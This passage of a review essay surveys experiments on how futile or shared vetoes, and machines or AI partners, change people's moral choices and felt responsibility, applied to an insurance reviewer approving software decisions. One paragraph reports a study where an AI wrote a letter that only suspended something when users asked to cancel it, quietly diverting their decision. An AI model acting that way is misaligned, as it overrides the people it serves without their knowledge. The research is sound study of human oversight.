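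*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), the earlier version of Bartling and Özdemir's paper, reported that where no norm condemned a selfish choice, people were more inclined to make it if somebody else could otherwise do so. It concluded that people do not use this excuse when a norm classifies the act as immoral. The published article says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. This caution is sensible, because failing to find an effect of groups does not show that there is none.

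A norm had much less effect in the markets that Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman ran with students in Amsterdam for *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020). Each market had five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine and gave its buyer and seller a profit to divide, which was €3.80 on the earliest trades and €0.20 on the last.

The markets differed in how easily other traders could replace somebody who held back. Some markets limited each person to one trade and others to three, so anyone who declined reduced the number of donations the market could cancel. In the rest, each person could make all fifteen trades, so if somebody held back for the sake of the vaccines, another trader could cancel the same donation.

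When a trade offered only a tiny profit, 16% of people tried to make it in the single-trade markets, 32% in markets where each person could make three trades, and 83% in markets where anyone could make every trade. In the last type of market, as many trades went through as one would expect if nobody cared about the vaccines.

Yet these traders still thought trading was wrong, and participants rated it about equally inappropriate whichever kind of market they had been in. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that people still held the norm but stopped following it. A reviewer could likewise sincerely tell an auditor that ending care for a patient with an open wound is unacceptable, and then sign the next such file.

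The 83% figure makes it unlikely that a few callous traders did all this by themselves, although in theory they could have once nothing limited how much each could trade. Ziegler and colleagues also ran markets made up only of people with mid-range concern for the vaccines, and told the participants so. Trade destroyed just as many donations in these markets, which suggests that people with ordinary scruples traded because they expected someone else to do it if they didn't.

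In the version of the study published in 2024, Ziegler and colleagues also changed traders' beliefs directly. Just before the thirteenth trade, they told some traders about an earlier session in which, on average, 8.5 of the ten traders had been active at that point, and told others about a session in which nobody had been. Those who heard about the busy session were more active themselves. This is good evidence that expecting others to trade makes people trade more, and it can't be explained by people assuming that others are like them. But hearing that nearly everyone trades might also make trading feel more acceptable, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from believing that refusal is futile.

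It isn't clear why a norm would hold for leprosy operations and fail for measles vaccine. The norm may have been weaker for the vaccine. Of Ziegler and colleagues' 1,022 participants, 841 thought it inappropriate to take €1 instead of donating €1.50, a smaller majority than 61 out of 62. The traders also had to decide again every few seconds while watching other people break the norm, which resembles a reviewer's working day more than a single considered choice does.

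### Conscientious colleagues can help or hurt

Conscientious colleagues make a refusal more worthwhile when one approval is enough to cause the harm, but they can make a good act less worthwhile when one such act is enough to prevent it. Campos-Mercade (2022) tested the second situation, which has the same structure as Darley and Latané's emergency, in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*

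Campos-Mercade recruited 378 people in Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 so that somebody else, who had nothing, would receive €5. They made this choice alone, in pairs and in threes, and in a group, one person's payment was enough for the other person to receive the €5. He then sorted people into pools of six according to whether they had paid when alone, and told them how many in their pool had paid. Some pools were mostly people who had paid, and others were mostly people who hadn't.

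He compared how often the original payers paid in each kind of pool. When they were deciding alone again, about 85% paid in either kind. In pairs, 69% paid if their pool contained few payers, but only 52% if it contained many. In threes, the shares were 60% and 40%. They paid less often in pools with many payers because they expected one of the others to pay. If they had cared less about the recipient, they would have paid less often when alone too.

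The recipient was better off with one potential helper than with several if more than roughly five in six people would pay when alone, because people in groups left the paying to each other. Below that share, the recipient did better with a group, which was more likely to contain at least one person who would pay.

Campos-Mercade found a similar tipping point, at about 80%, when he reanalysed 80 earlier bystander studies. In 48 of them, the person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander. He warns that the method itself produces part of this pattern, because both sides of the comparison use the same noisy estimate of how often lone bystanders help. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a different experiment in which individuals also gave less when others could give, but the recipient ended up with more.

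Groups have no such advantage when one approval is enough to cause the harm. One conscientious person among eight can rescue the recipient in Campos-Mercade's game, but can't save the mice if anyone else in the group approves.

### Money, students and repeated play

Participants in the mouse and charity experiments earned money by approving. The insurer's reviewer earns the same salary whether or not she approves, so she may have less need of an excuse. On the other hand, refusing takes time and may lose her some of her manager's goodwill, and she faces this on file after file, whereas a participant who refused gave up €10 once or twice.

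The bigger difference is how large the harm is relative to what the person would lose by refusing. Falk and colleagues' estimates imply that, among people who weighed the consequences, the typical person minded the death of eight mice about four times as much as losing €10. Such a person should take the money once the chance that their choice decides the outcome drops below a quarter, whereas the reviewer's threshold was half a percent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what people do when the harm is far larger than what they would lose by refusing. If the reviewer gave up as early as the participants did, she would be making a mistake, even though many of them were not.

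People in groups may also approve because the guilt feels smaller when they share it, whatever they think a refusal would achieve. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on a moral transgression in *Moral transgressions by groups*. They found more votes for it when more votes were needed to pass it, even among votes that decided the outcome. Shared guilt could therefore explain some of the rise in the mouse experiment. It is a less likely explanation for the charity groups that chose in turn, because people there behaved so differently depending on whether the donation was still there.

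Most participants were students in Bonn, Hamburg, Zurich, Amsterdam and Tilburg. Reviewers are older, and some have been professionally trained in when to refuse, so a larger share of them could refuse on principle than in the experiments. These differences seem less likely to change how people respond to evidence that refusing doesn't work, and reviewers have had more time than students to collect such evidence.

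In an earlier mouse experiment, Falk and Szech (2013) found that 46.0% of people deciding alone would accept €10 for a mouse's death, whereas 72.2% of sellers bargaining with a buyer would accept €10 or less. They concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling and colleagues pointed out that the people deciding alone chose once, while the sellers bargained for ten rounds and counted as willing if they accepted such a price in any of them.

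Bartling and colleagues therefore tested choices inside and outside a market, made either once or over ten rounds, with leprosy operations in place of mice. When people chose only once, 41.2% would take 10 francs or less outside a market and 41.8% in one. Over ten rounds, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Repetition had produced the gap, and the market had added little or nothing. Some of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's lowest price across the ten rounds. With each person's median price instead, about 57% were willing in both ten-round versions, still well above the 41% for a single choice.

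This criticism does not apply to the later mouse experiment, in which everyone chose once, whether alone or in a group. The charity experiment did repeat the choice, but repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone. The two mouse papers seem to share some data. In both, 124 people decided alone, and 46.0% of them chose the killing. If that figure was too low by chance, both papers would have exaggerated their effects, which is a good reason to give more weight to the charity results.

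Researchers still disagree about the effect of markets themselves. Ziegler and colleagues had some people repeat the individual choice as often as others traded, which removes the problem that Bartling and colleagues identified. Over four rounds, about 59% of those choosing individually gave up a donation at least once for no more than it was worth, compared with about 89% of people in single-trade markets. The much larger increase on the least profitable trades, from 16% to 83%, came from comparing one market with another, so it doesn't depend on how that disagreement is resolved.

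### What carries over to a paid reviewer

The direction of these results probably applies to the insurer's reviewer better than their size does. People approved more often when a refusal was likely to fail, whether the harm fell on mice, sick children or people who needed a vaccine. But an effect of 13 or 19 points among students who could receive €10 can't be used to estimate how many files a reviewer will wrongly sign.

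The effect of experience is the most worrying finding for the insurer. Participants in the charity experiment became noticeably less willing to refuse after seeing one failure, and a reviewer may see dozens. The insurer might naturally send her a report on what happened to each file she refused, which should encourage her if her vetoes mostly hold. But if they mostly fail, an accurate report will probably make her refuse less, even on files where a one-in-ten chance of saving the visits is well worth an hour of her time. The insurer would then have to fix the process before reporting the results.

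Reviewers may also misread each other. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, participants who had traded in markets where others could easily replace them underestimated how much their fellow traders cared about the vaccines. A reviewer who sees her colleagues sign nearly everything may similarly decide that they don't mind patients losing their nurses, when they are actually signing for the same reason she is. Her own signature then helps discourage them from refusing.

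The experimenters took care to hide who had chosen what, but a reviewer signs her name on the file. This could make her more reluctant to approve if she expects to answer to the patient's family, or more reluctant to refuse if she expects to answer mainly to a manager who wants the file closed. None of these experiments included a manager, so we can't tell from them which pressure would be stronger.

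In all of these experiments, other people made refusal futile, and anyone who refused risked watching them keep the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that such social motives should matter less if something other than the group's choices determined the chance of being pivotal. A reviewer may sign because she thinks the software will end the visits on Friday whatever she answers, but she has less reason to sign out of resentment, because the software doesn't gain €10 at her expense.

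## Experiments with a machine as the other decision-maker

The other deciders in the group experiments were always human, so those experiments can't show whether people would also approve more readily if software made refusal futile. A few experiments replaced the other human decider with a computer, an algorithm or a robot. Several of these were developed from a simple game in which a refusal always took effect.

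### Two people who can each say no

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had one person choose how to split money with a recipient who had no say. The chooser could take 6 and leave the recipient 1, or split the money so that each got 5. When choosing alone, 26% took the unequal split. In another version, two people chose at the same time, and the recipient got 1 only if both chose the unequal split. The share who chose it rose to 65%.

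Either chooser could have guaranteed the recipient a fair share by refusing, just as either signer could keep a patient's visits going if the insurer needed two signatures to end them. A refusal was unnecessary if the other chooser also refused, but it was never futile, so a belief that refusing is futile can't explain the rise.

Weighing the consequences doesn't explain it either. Let q be the chance that the other person chooses the unequal split. If the chooser picks it too, then with probability q she gains 1 and the recipient loses 4. The recipient's expected loss is four times her expected gain whatever q is, just as when she decides alone. She might also count the extra unit her partner gains, which makes the unequal split look slightly better in pairs. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, people who took the money got their €10 for certain, and only the expected harm fell as their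 chance of being pivotal fell. The insurer's reviewer is like the mouse groups, because signing spares her the paperwork and the awkward talk whether or not her refusal would have held.

Dana and colleagues thought that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and that they behave worse when it is unclear who caused what. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, argue that this explanation doesn't fit the version with two choosers, because a recipient who gets 1 knows that both choosers were selfish, so neither can hide it. The payoffs support their view that diffusion of responsibility is the likelier cause.

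### A computer that chooses if you wait

Dana and colleagues also ran a version in which one person chose between the same two splits, but a computer picked one at random if she took too long. The recipient never learned whether the person or the computer had chosen. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that the computer cut off 7 of the 29 choosers, although the timer left enough time for anyone who wanted to answer. Of the 22 who did answer, 12 (55%) took the unequal split.

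Only 10 of the 29 (34%) chose the fair split in time, compared with 74% when there was no computer. Yet the computer never overrode anyone's choice, so a person who wanted the recipient to have 5 only had to click. Some of the seven who didn't choose in time may just have been slow, but waiting also gave them an even chance of the extra money without having to choose it.

This resembles level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A reviewer who lets the Friday deadline pass may likewise be glad that the visits end without her name on the decision, even if she does not think refusing is futile.

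Van der Weele and colleagues also added the timer to two games in which people responded to something another player had just done to them. In one, a player could send money to a second player, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player could return a share or keep it all. Second players returned money about as often with the timer as without it, and across both games the computer cut off only 2 of 256 decisions. They conclude that people's willingness to repay kindness or harm is harder to undermine than their generosity to a stranger. A family doctor who had to approve the same decision for someone she had treated for years might be less inclined to let the clock run out than the insurer's reviewer, who has never met the patient.

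### Replacing the partner with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, ran the two-chooser game in Jena with 399 participants. The unequal split gave a chooser €12 and the recipient €2, while the equal split gave everyone €10. Some people chose alone and some chose in pairs. In a third version, a computer chose for one member of the pair, who still received the money.

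Participants knew that the computer picked the unequal split as often as people had in earlier pairs, so they had the same reasons to expect a selfish choice from a computer as from a person. The computer's partner stood to gain the same amount as before, so kindness toward that person could not explain a difference.

Before learning the result, choosers rated how responsible they felt for it on a scale from 0 to 100. People with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible than people choosing alone. Those with a computer partner gave ratings another 2 points lower, a gap too small to tell from chance. The computer thus seems to have relieved people of about as much responsibility as a human partner did. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected it to relieve them of less, since a computer has no free will and can't suffer from blame. (Observers may see a small difference: *Does AI and Human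 Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that they shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one.)

Choosers felt 19 points more responsible for their partner's earnings when a computer chose on the partner's behalf, which makes sense because the partner had no say. Guilt ratings hardly differed between the versions.

The choices themselves followed the expected order, with people deciding alone making the fewest selfish choices and people with a human partner making the most, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, cite Kirchkamp and Strobel as evidence that sharing a decision with an AI makes people more selfish, much as sharing it with a person does. The data neither support this claim nor rule it out. With about 61 choosers in each version, the experiment would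 more often than not have missed a rise as large as the 12.6 points in the mouse study. Dana and colleagues found a much larger rise, but it was probably an overestimate because only 20 people in their study decided in pairs.

The firmer result is that choosers felt less responsible, even though every one of them had a working veto. If the insurer's reviewers say they don't feel responsible for what the software does, the insurer can't conclude that they think refusing is futile or that they are approving more than they otherwise would.

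### When choices train an algorithm

A person's answers can also affect later decisions by teaching a machine what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had people make thirty choices about how to split money with a partner, and paid out one of them at random. An algorithm trained on these choices then made a thirty-first, which accounted for half of what people earned. The table shows the share of selfish choices when the chooser's interests conflicted with the partner's.

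| Where the algorithm's examples came from | Whom its choice affected | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser only | The chooser and partner | 66% |
| The chooser only | A different pair | 69% |
| Half from the chooser, half from one other person | Both pairs | 80% |
| 1% from the chooser, the rest from 99 other people | The chooser and partner | 80% |

People who supplied only part of the examples had less control over their own later earnings, so they might have taken more money now to make up for it. The second row of the table counts against this explanation, because the people in that row had no control over what the algorithm would pay them but chose much like the people in the first row.

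Selfishness rose by the same amount whether people supplied half of the algorithm's training examples or a hundredth, which suggests they weren't working out how much difference each choice made. It rose even though the experimenters still paid out one of the thirty choices exactly as the person had made it, so the chooser had as much influence as ever over that half of the money. Each choice both trained the algorithm and could decide the partner's payment. The excuse that "my choice hardly counts" was true only of the algorithm, but people seem to have applied it to the partner as well.

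Each version had only about thirty choosers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Klockmann and colleagues also asked most participants what they expected of other people. Those who expected selfishness were more selfish themselves, except when they supplied only 1% of the examples. The researchers suggest that people who know they are not pivotal don't also need the excuse that others are just as bad. But that version had only 29 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

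The insurer could create the same confusion by accident. Suppose it tells its reviewers that their answers, along with those of hundreds of colleagues, help train the next version of the software. A reviewer may conclude that her refusals hardly matter, even though a single refusal would still keep this patient's nurse coming. The insurer would do better to explain a refusal's effect on the patient separately from its effect on the software.

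### Preferring to let the machine decide

An approver who signs everything is close to letting the software decide, and some people want that even when they could easily decide themselves. Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 people a choice between two real or hypothetical donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven. Participants could choose for themselves or hand the choice over, some to an AI and others to another person. In the first study, 17% handed it to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, which was larger and more representative, 28% handed it to the AI and 18% to a person. People who handed over the choice felt less responsible for it, especially if they gave it to an AI.

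Participants also seem to have adjusted their opinion of the AI to suit themselves. Those who could hand it a decision with real consequences rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 among those whose decision was hypothetical. When participants could hand the decision only to another person, real consequences did not change their ratings of AI. The difference is small, but Hüholt and Szech assigned people to the versions at random, so the first group is unlikely to have thought more highly of AI to begin with.

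This makes automation bias harder to distinguish from an excuse. A reviewer who says the software probably knows best may sincerely believe it, yet have come to believe it because it relieves her of responsibility. Asking whether she would have refused if her answer were final won't reveal this, because she no longer objects.

### Drone overseers with one action left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues studied drone overseers who, like approvers, had to respond to a machine's recommendation. Those who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the rest. How far this finding applies to futile vetoes depends on what a refusal could do at each stage.

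Participants watched a forty-second video of each flight and then had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Afterward they learned whether the drone had survived and, if not, why. They rated their responsibility only after the tenth and last flight, in which every action led to a crash. The ratings used a seven-point scale and statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

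Participants with six actions felt more responsible for the tenth crash than participants with one, though nobody could have prevented it. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on how many actions the screen offered, not on what those actions could achieve. This is understandable, because participants didn't know that every action would fail. Someone who had picked one of two actions could easily think the other would have worked.

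Participants with one action did not shift the blame to the software's developer, whom all four groups rated about equally. The results for the software itself are unclear because the paper reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions but concludes that ratings did not change.

A designer could exploit this by adding options that do nothing. Suppose the insurer's screen offers "approve", "approve with comment" and "refer back", and the visits end on Friday whichever one the reviewer picks. She may well feel responsible for an outcome she has no power over. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this, and argue that such pseudo-choices should not count as human oversight under the EU's AI Act.

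Faas and colleagues give two totals for the rare cases in which participants rejected every action. Their counts by group are 22 rejections with one selectable action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, which makes 50 out of 2,800 decisions. Their discussion gives the total as 44 and doesn't explain the difference. The 274 people in the analysis would have made 2,740 decisions, so at least one of the counts may include the six people whom the researchers excluded. Participants with one selectable action rejected it in about 3% of decisions, more than twice the rate in the other groups combined, but a few participants who rejected repeatedly could account for that.

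A rejection could not save the drone, but it was not a futile veto. On the first nine flights, the software proposed the action that would save the drone. When only one action was left, approving it saved the drone and rejecting it let the drone crash, so Δ was −1, meaning that refusing caused the harm. An approver with a futile veto thinks the action is harmful and expects it to happen anyway. These participants had seen the software be right nine times and had little reason to object. The software also never went ahead after a rejection, so if a participant rejected everything, no action was taken.

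Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, report other results from the same experiment. Participants with one available action decided faster and felt less autonomous than those with two or six. They also found the work less meaningful, and this difference grew as the flights went on. Enjoyment of the task did not differ measurably, but the session took only about forty minutes, and the result may not hold for a reviewer who has had only one available action for a year.

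The same paper mentions a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began altering the details to change the system's decisions. The insurer's reviewer might likewise stop refusing and start describing wounds as worse than they are. This could save a patient's visits, but it would corrupt the records that everyone else relies on. An auditor counting refusals would also wrongly conclude that the reviewer agreed with the software.

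### When the machine has already checked

People may also let a fault through because they trust a machine to have caught it. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others saw defects already marked in red and believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards and made the marks. The marks were perfect on the first 240 boards, but Panda missed five defects on the last 80.

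Participants who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average. Those who worked after the robot found 3.3, which means they missed about twice as many. The evidence is not strong, because the reported test statistic implies that a gap this large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time if the robot had no effect.

The robot's partners seemed to work as diligently as the other group. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board, took about the same time and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think the robot's partners kept up the routine but paid less attention to what they saw. An insurer that timed its reviewers and checked that they had opened every page would not detect such a drop in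 attention.

This is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task with a team than one would alone. As with giving up on a veto, the person expects her contribution to add little. But the inspector thinks her check is redundant, while the discouraged reviewer thinks her refusal won't change the outcome. The inspector might look harder if she saw some of the robot's misses, but showing the reviewer more of the software's mistakes would only give her more files that she wants to refuse and thinks she can't.

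Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people loaf when they work with machines. In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people pack cotton balls into gift bags with a robot or a person, and found no drop in performance. *Idle Minds* reports a series of experiments on people working with AI teammates, in which the effect varied.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have told some people that a machine will override their refusal, told others that it won't, and compared what they do. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which participants used an AI to write a letter cancelling something. In one version, the AI wrote a letter that only suspended it, and 45 of 60 participants sent that letter. Only 7 sent one that cancelled, compared with 88% of participants whose AI did as they asked. The AI kept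 most people from carrying out their decision without openly overruling anyone. But the researchers asked about people's intentions only after the letters had been sent, so some participants may not have noticed the switch. The experiment also didn't test how people decide when they expect an AI to divert their decision.

A direct test could have a machine propose to cancel a €15 donation to a charity. The participant earns €1 for approving, which stands in for the hour the insurer's reviewer saves by signing. If she approves, the donation is lost. If she refuses, the machine cancels it anyway with a probability she knows: 0%, 50%, 90% or 100%, depending on the version of the test.

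Δ is then 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0, and a refusal saves an average of €15, €7.50, €1.50 or nothing. Somebody who cares as much about the charity's money as her own should refuse in every version but the last. Somebody who cares a tenth as much should refuse only in the first. The experimenters would need to measure separately how much each person would pay to save the donation for certain, so that they could distinguish participants who had sensibly stopped refusing from those who had rounded a small chance down to zero. Anyone who refused at 100% would be doing so on principle, or for some benefit other than saving the donation.

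Another version would separate futility from redundancy. The machine would have its own safety check, so the donation would be lost 10% of the time if the participant approves and never if she refuses. Δ is 0.1, the same as when the machine overrides 90% of refusals. If people care only about the difference they make, they should refuse equally often in both versions. If they refuse less when the donation is almost certainly lost, then hopelessness reduces refusals even when Δ is the same.

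The experimenters should also vary whether a machine, another participant or the roll of a die can overrule the participant, keeping the probability the same in each case. If people behaved differently with the machine than with the die, that would mean they respond to machines as such. If they gave up more readily when another participant could overrule them, resentment or shared guilt would be a likely reason.

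An approver at work usually has to guess how often a refusal will stop the machine. Some participants should therefore learn the override rate only by seeing what happens when they refuse, and all should be paid to estimate it accurately. Others could be offered the rate at no charge and choose whether to see it. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues say the most studied kind of moral wiggle room is avoiding information about how one's choice will affect others, which lets people be selfish without appearing so. A participant who chose not to find out whether refusals work, and then approved because they probably don't, would be using futility as an excuse.

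The timing of the questions also matters. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about responsibility before people knew the outcome, while Faas and colleagues asked after a crash, when participants had a reason to deny responsibility. The new experiment could include the questions both before and after the outcome is known. It should measure responsibility separately from the feeling of control that button-press studies measure, because a person may feel fully in control of her refusal and still know that it will achieve nothing.

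The researchers would need about 240 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one in the mouse experiment. Measuring the four override rates alone would take nearly a thousand participants, less than a fifth of the number Hüholt and Szech recruited.

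## Button-press studies of felt control

A reviewer whose refusal keeps a nurse's visits going may not feel that she caused them to continue. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action the *sense of agency*, and they usually study it by having people press a key and see what follows. In most of these experiments the key press does cause the outcome, so researchers can test whether people feel less in control of an outcome they caused when somebody else could have acted.

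### Asking people, and timing them

The direct way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt over an outcome. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, warn that such ratings can be biased because people tend to overestimate their own part in events. Ratings can also be above the minimum when people have no way to act. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, had people watch a circle grow on a screen and stop by itself, with nothing to press. They rated their control at 32 on average, on a scale from 1 to 100.

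The indirect way to measure felt control is to ask people to judge time. A participant presses a key, and a moment later something happens, such as a tone. She then holds down the space bar for as long as the gap seemed to last. Her score is the time she holds the bar divided by the actual gap, so holding it for 720 milliseconds after an 800-millisecond gap gives 0.9. People usually judge the gap to be shorter when they caused the effect by a deliberate press, which researchers call *temporal binding*. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the early experiments, in which people read the times off a clock. A deliberate press and its effect seemed closer together than they were, whereas an involuntary movement and its effect seemed further apart.

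Many researchers take a shorter judged gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, at a level below conscious judgement. This measure is appealing partly because participants are unlikely to know how to adjust their answers to look better.

Researchers dispute whether this method measures agency at all. Le and colleagues, who use it, cite experiments in which people also judged the gap between two events to be shorter when one caused the other without anyone intending it. Some experimenters have found as much shortening for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones, though others have not. The judged gap may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused the other, rather than a feeling of having caused it oneself.

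An experiment with a toy robot adds to this doubt. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues had 32 people judge the time between a key press and a tone. People judged it shortest when they pressed the key themselves, but they also judged it shorter when they watched the experimenter or the robot press the key than when a computer played two tones. The researchers interpret this as a sense of agency on another's behalf. If they are right, a short judged gap can't show that a person feels an action was her own.

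### A press that works while somebody else could act

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, recruited strangers in pairs and told them they would play a game together, with one of them in a brain scanner, but each actually played with a computer program. A balloon swelled toward a pin at an unpredictable speed, and the participant could press a button to stop it. She lost between 1 and 30 points if she stopped it, with smaller losses the longer she waited, and between 80 and 99 if it burst. She played half of the 60 rounds alone. In the other half, the co-player could also stop the balloon, in which case she lost nothing.

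The researchers analysed only the rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon herself. A red frame appeared around her picture as soon as she pressed, so she knew she had done it. Yet participants rated their control about half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 8, when the co-player could have acted. This result comes from 20 of the 24 people scanned, because the researchers excluded four, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to almost a full point. The drop was smaller, but not significantly smaller, among another 19 people who played outside the scanner.

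The co-player could stop the balloon but not restart it, so the participant's action was sometimes redundant but never futile, as in Dana and colleagues' game with two choosers.

The lower ratings might have been accurate. When a participant played alone and did nothing, the balloon burst. When she did nothing with the co-player present, it burst in only about 45% of cases, because the co-player stopped it in the rest. The difference made by her press, Δ, therefore fell from 1 to roughly 0.45. A participant who took "control" to mean this difference should have given a lower rating when the co-player was present, perhaps much lower than the ratings participants actually gave.

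### Whether the feeling is an excuse

People might also say they had less control to avoid blame for a loss, but Beyer and colleagues reject this explanation. People felt less in control after larger losses, whether or not they were alone, and having a co-player lowered ratings by about the same amount whatever the loss. Somebody looking for an excuse would presumably have blamed the co-player most after the largest losses.

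The researchers had argued the same from brain recordings in an earlier paper, *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017). Participants had to stop a rolling ball before it fell off the end of a slope. When another player could also have stopped it, participants reported less control, and their brain's electrical response to learning the result was weaker. That response would be hard to produce on purpose, so the co-player seems to have changed how people took in the result as well as what they said about it.

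This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against a deliberate excuse. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest tendency to blame the co-player more after larger losses. Participants also had little reason to make excuses, because the most they could lose in the rounds that counted was 30 points, worth three pence. A reviewer whose patient ends up in hospital has a much stronger reason to make one.

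*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* supports the argument with a different task. Its 40 participants took more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, but this bias was about the same size whether they decided alone, in pairs or in groups.

Beyer and colleagues think the feeling changes earlier, while people are deciding. In their account, having to guess what the co-player will do makes it harder to choose when to press, and a harder choice feels less like one's own. The scans fit this account only loosely. Several brain regions associated with thinking about other people were more active when the co-player could act. One of them, the precuneus, was also more active in rounds where people felt less control, but after correcting for having tested four regions, a link that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers also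 found no sign that precuneus activity accounted for the co-player's effect on felt control.

### A robot, a faulty pump and a smiling face

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) repeated the balloon game with Cozmo, a toy robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. In a second experiment, they replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. In a third, participants played with the robot on one day and with a person on another, seeing only the person's hand.

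Le and colleagues tested whether the partner needs a body. Participants played online with "Bobby", an artificial partner that appeared as a smiling face and could stop a growing circle. The second experiment also included rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act. The table shows average control ratings for rounds in which the participant stopped the circle.

| Experiment | People | Other possible actor | Control when alone | Control with the other |
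|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciardo and colleagues, first (1–8) | 30 | Robot | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Second | 30 | Faulty pump | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Third | 26 | Robot or person | 6.58 | 6.28 |
| Le and colleagues, first (1–100) | 123 | Bobby | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Second | 102 | Bobby | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Second | 102 | None (Bobby only watched) | 71.6 | 69.7 |

In the third experiment with the robot, the robot and the person did not differ measurably in their effect on felt control. The pump had no significant effect. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they think the other party has intentions, and that a passive device does not have this effect.

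The experimenters programmed the pump to stop the balloon as often as the robot would if the participant did nothing, so the pump could also have spared participants from acting. If people had been rating only the difference they made, the pump should have lowered their ratings as much as the robot did. Ratings fell by an estimated 0.29 with the robot and 0.09 with the pump, but Ciardo and colleagues did not test whether the two effects differed, and a difference of that size between two groups of 30 could easily be chance. People who played with the pumps also stopped the balloon earlier and felt less control throughout, perhaps because they distrusted the equipment.

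The comparison with Bobby watching is more reliable because the same people played every version. His presence measurably changed how much control they felt only when he could act. For the insurer's reviewer, a colleague who could also refuse might therefore affect her sense of control more than a manager who reads her decisions but can't change them.

It is harder to say whether she would think of the insurer's software as a robot or a pump. A timer that ends the visits on Friday seems closer to the pump. An AI agent that has a name and gives reasons for ending the visits seems closer to Cozmo or Bobby, and might weaken her sense of control more, even if she has the same power to refuse in both cases.

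### When ratings and timing disagree

Le and colleagues also asked participants to judge the time between their press and its effect. When Bobby could act, people said they had less control but judged the gap to be shorter, which is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency. The average timing score was 0.98 alone and 0.91 with Bobby in the first experiment, and 0.89 alone and 0.84 with Bobby in the second. The difference is only about a twentieth of a second.

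They suggest that people had more of a choice when Bobby was there. A participant who was alone had to press or take the largest loss, whereas with Bobby she could leave the pressing to him. If she pressed anyway, the act may have felt more like her own, even though she judged that she had less control over the result. Similarly, an approver could feel that she chose to object when she didn't have to, yet doubt that the outcome was up to her.

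The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the timing evidence for it is weak. They argue that Bobby shortened the judged gap only when he could act. But the score when he only watched, 0.87, did not differ significantly from the score when he could act or when people were alone.

Silver and colleagues cite studies in which the two measures were weakly related or unrelated, so a claim that some arrangement "reduces the sense of agency" is incomplete unless it names the measure. The ratings are closer to what an insurer would want to know, because a reviewer can act on a belief that she doesn't control the outcome, while nobody has shown that misjudging a fraction of a second would affect what she does.

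### Pressing the key under orders

The two measures agree better when somebody orders the press. Emilie Caspar and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this experiment in 2016, and McCauley (2025) describes it in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of Caspar's book. Two strangers sit facing each other, and one can give the other a real, painful electric shock by pressing a button. In one set of 60 rounds, the person with the button decides whether to press it and earns five pence for each shock. In another 60 rounds, an experimenter standing by the table decides instead, usually ordering 30 shocks. The two people swap roles halfway through.

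Participants judged the gap between the press and its effect to be longer when they followed orders than when they chose freely. They also said they felt less responsible for what they did under orders. The judged gap was longer even when they were ordered not to give a shock, so they weren't merely distancing themselves from the pain they caused.

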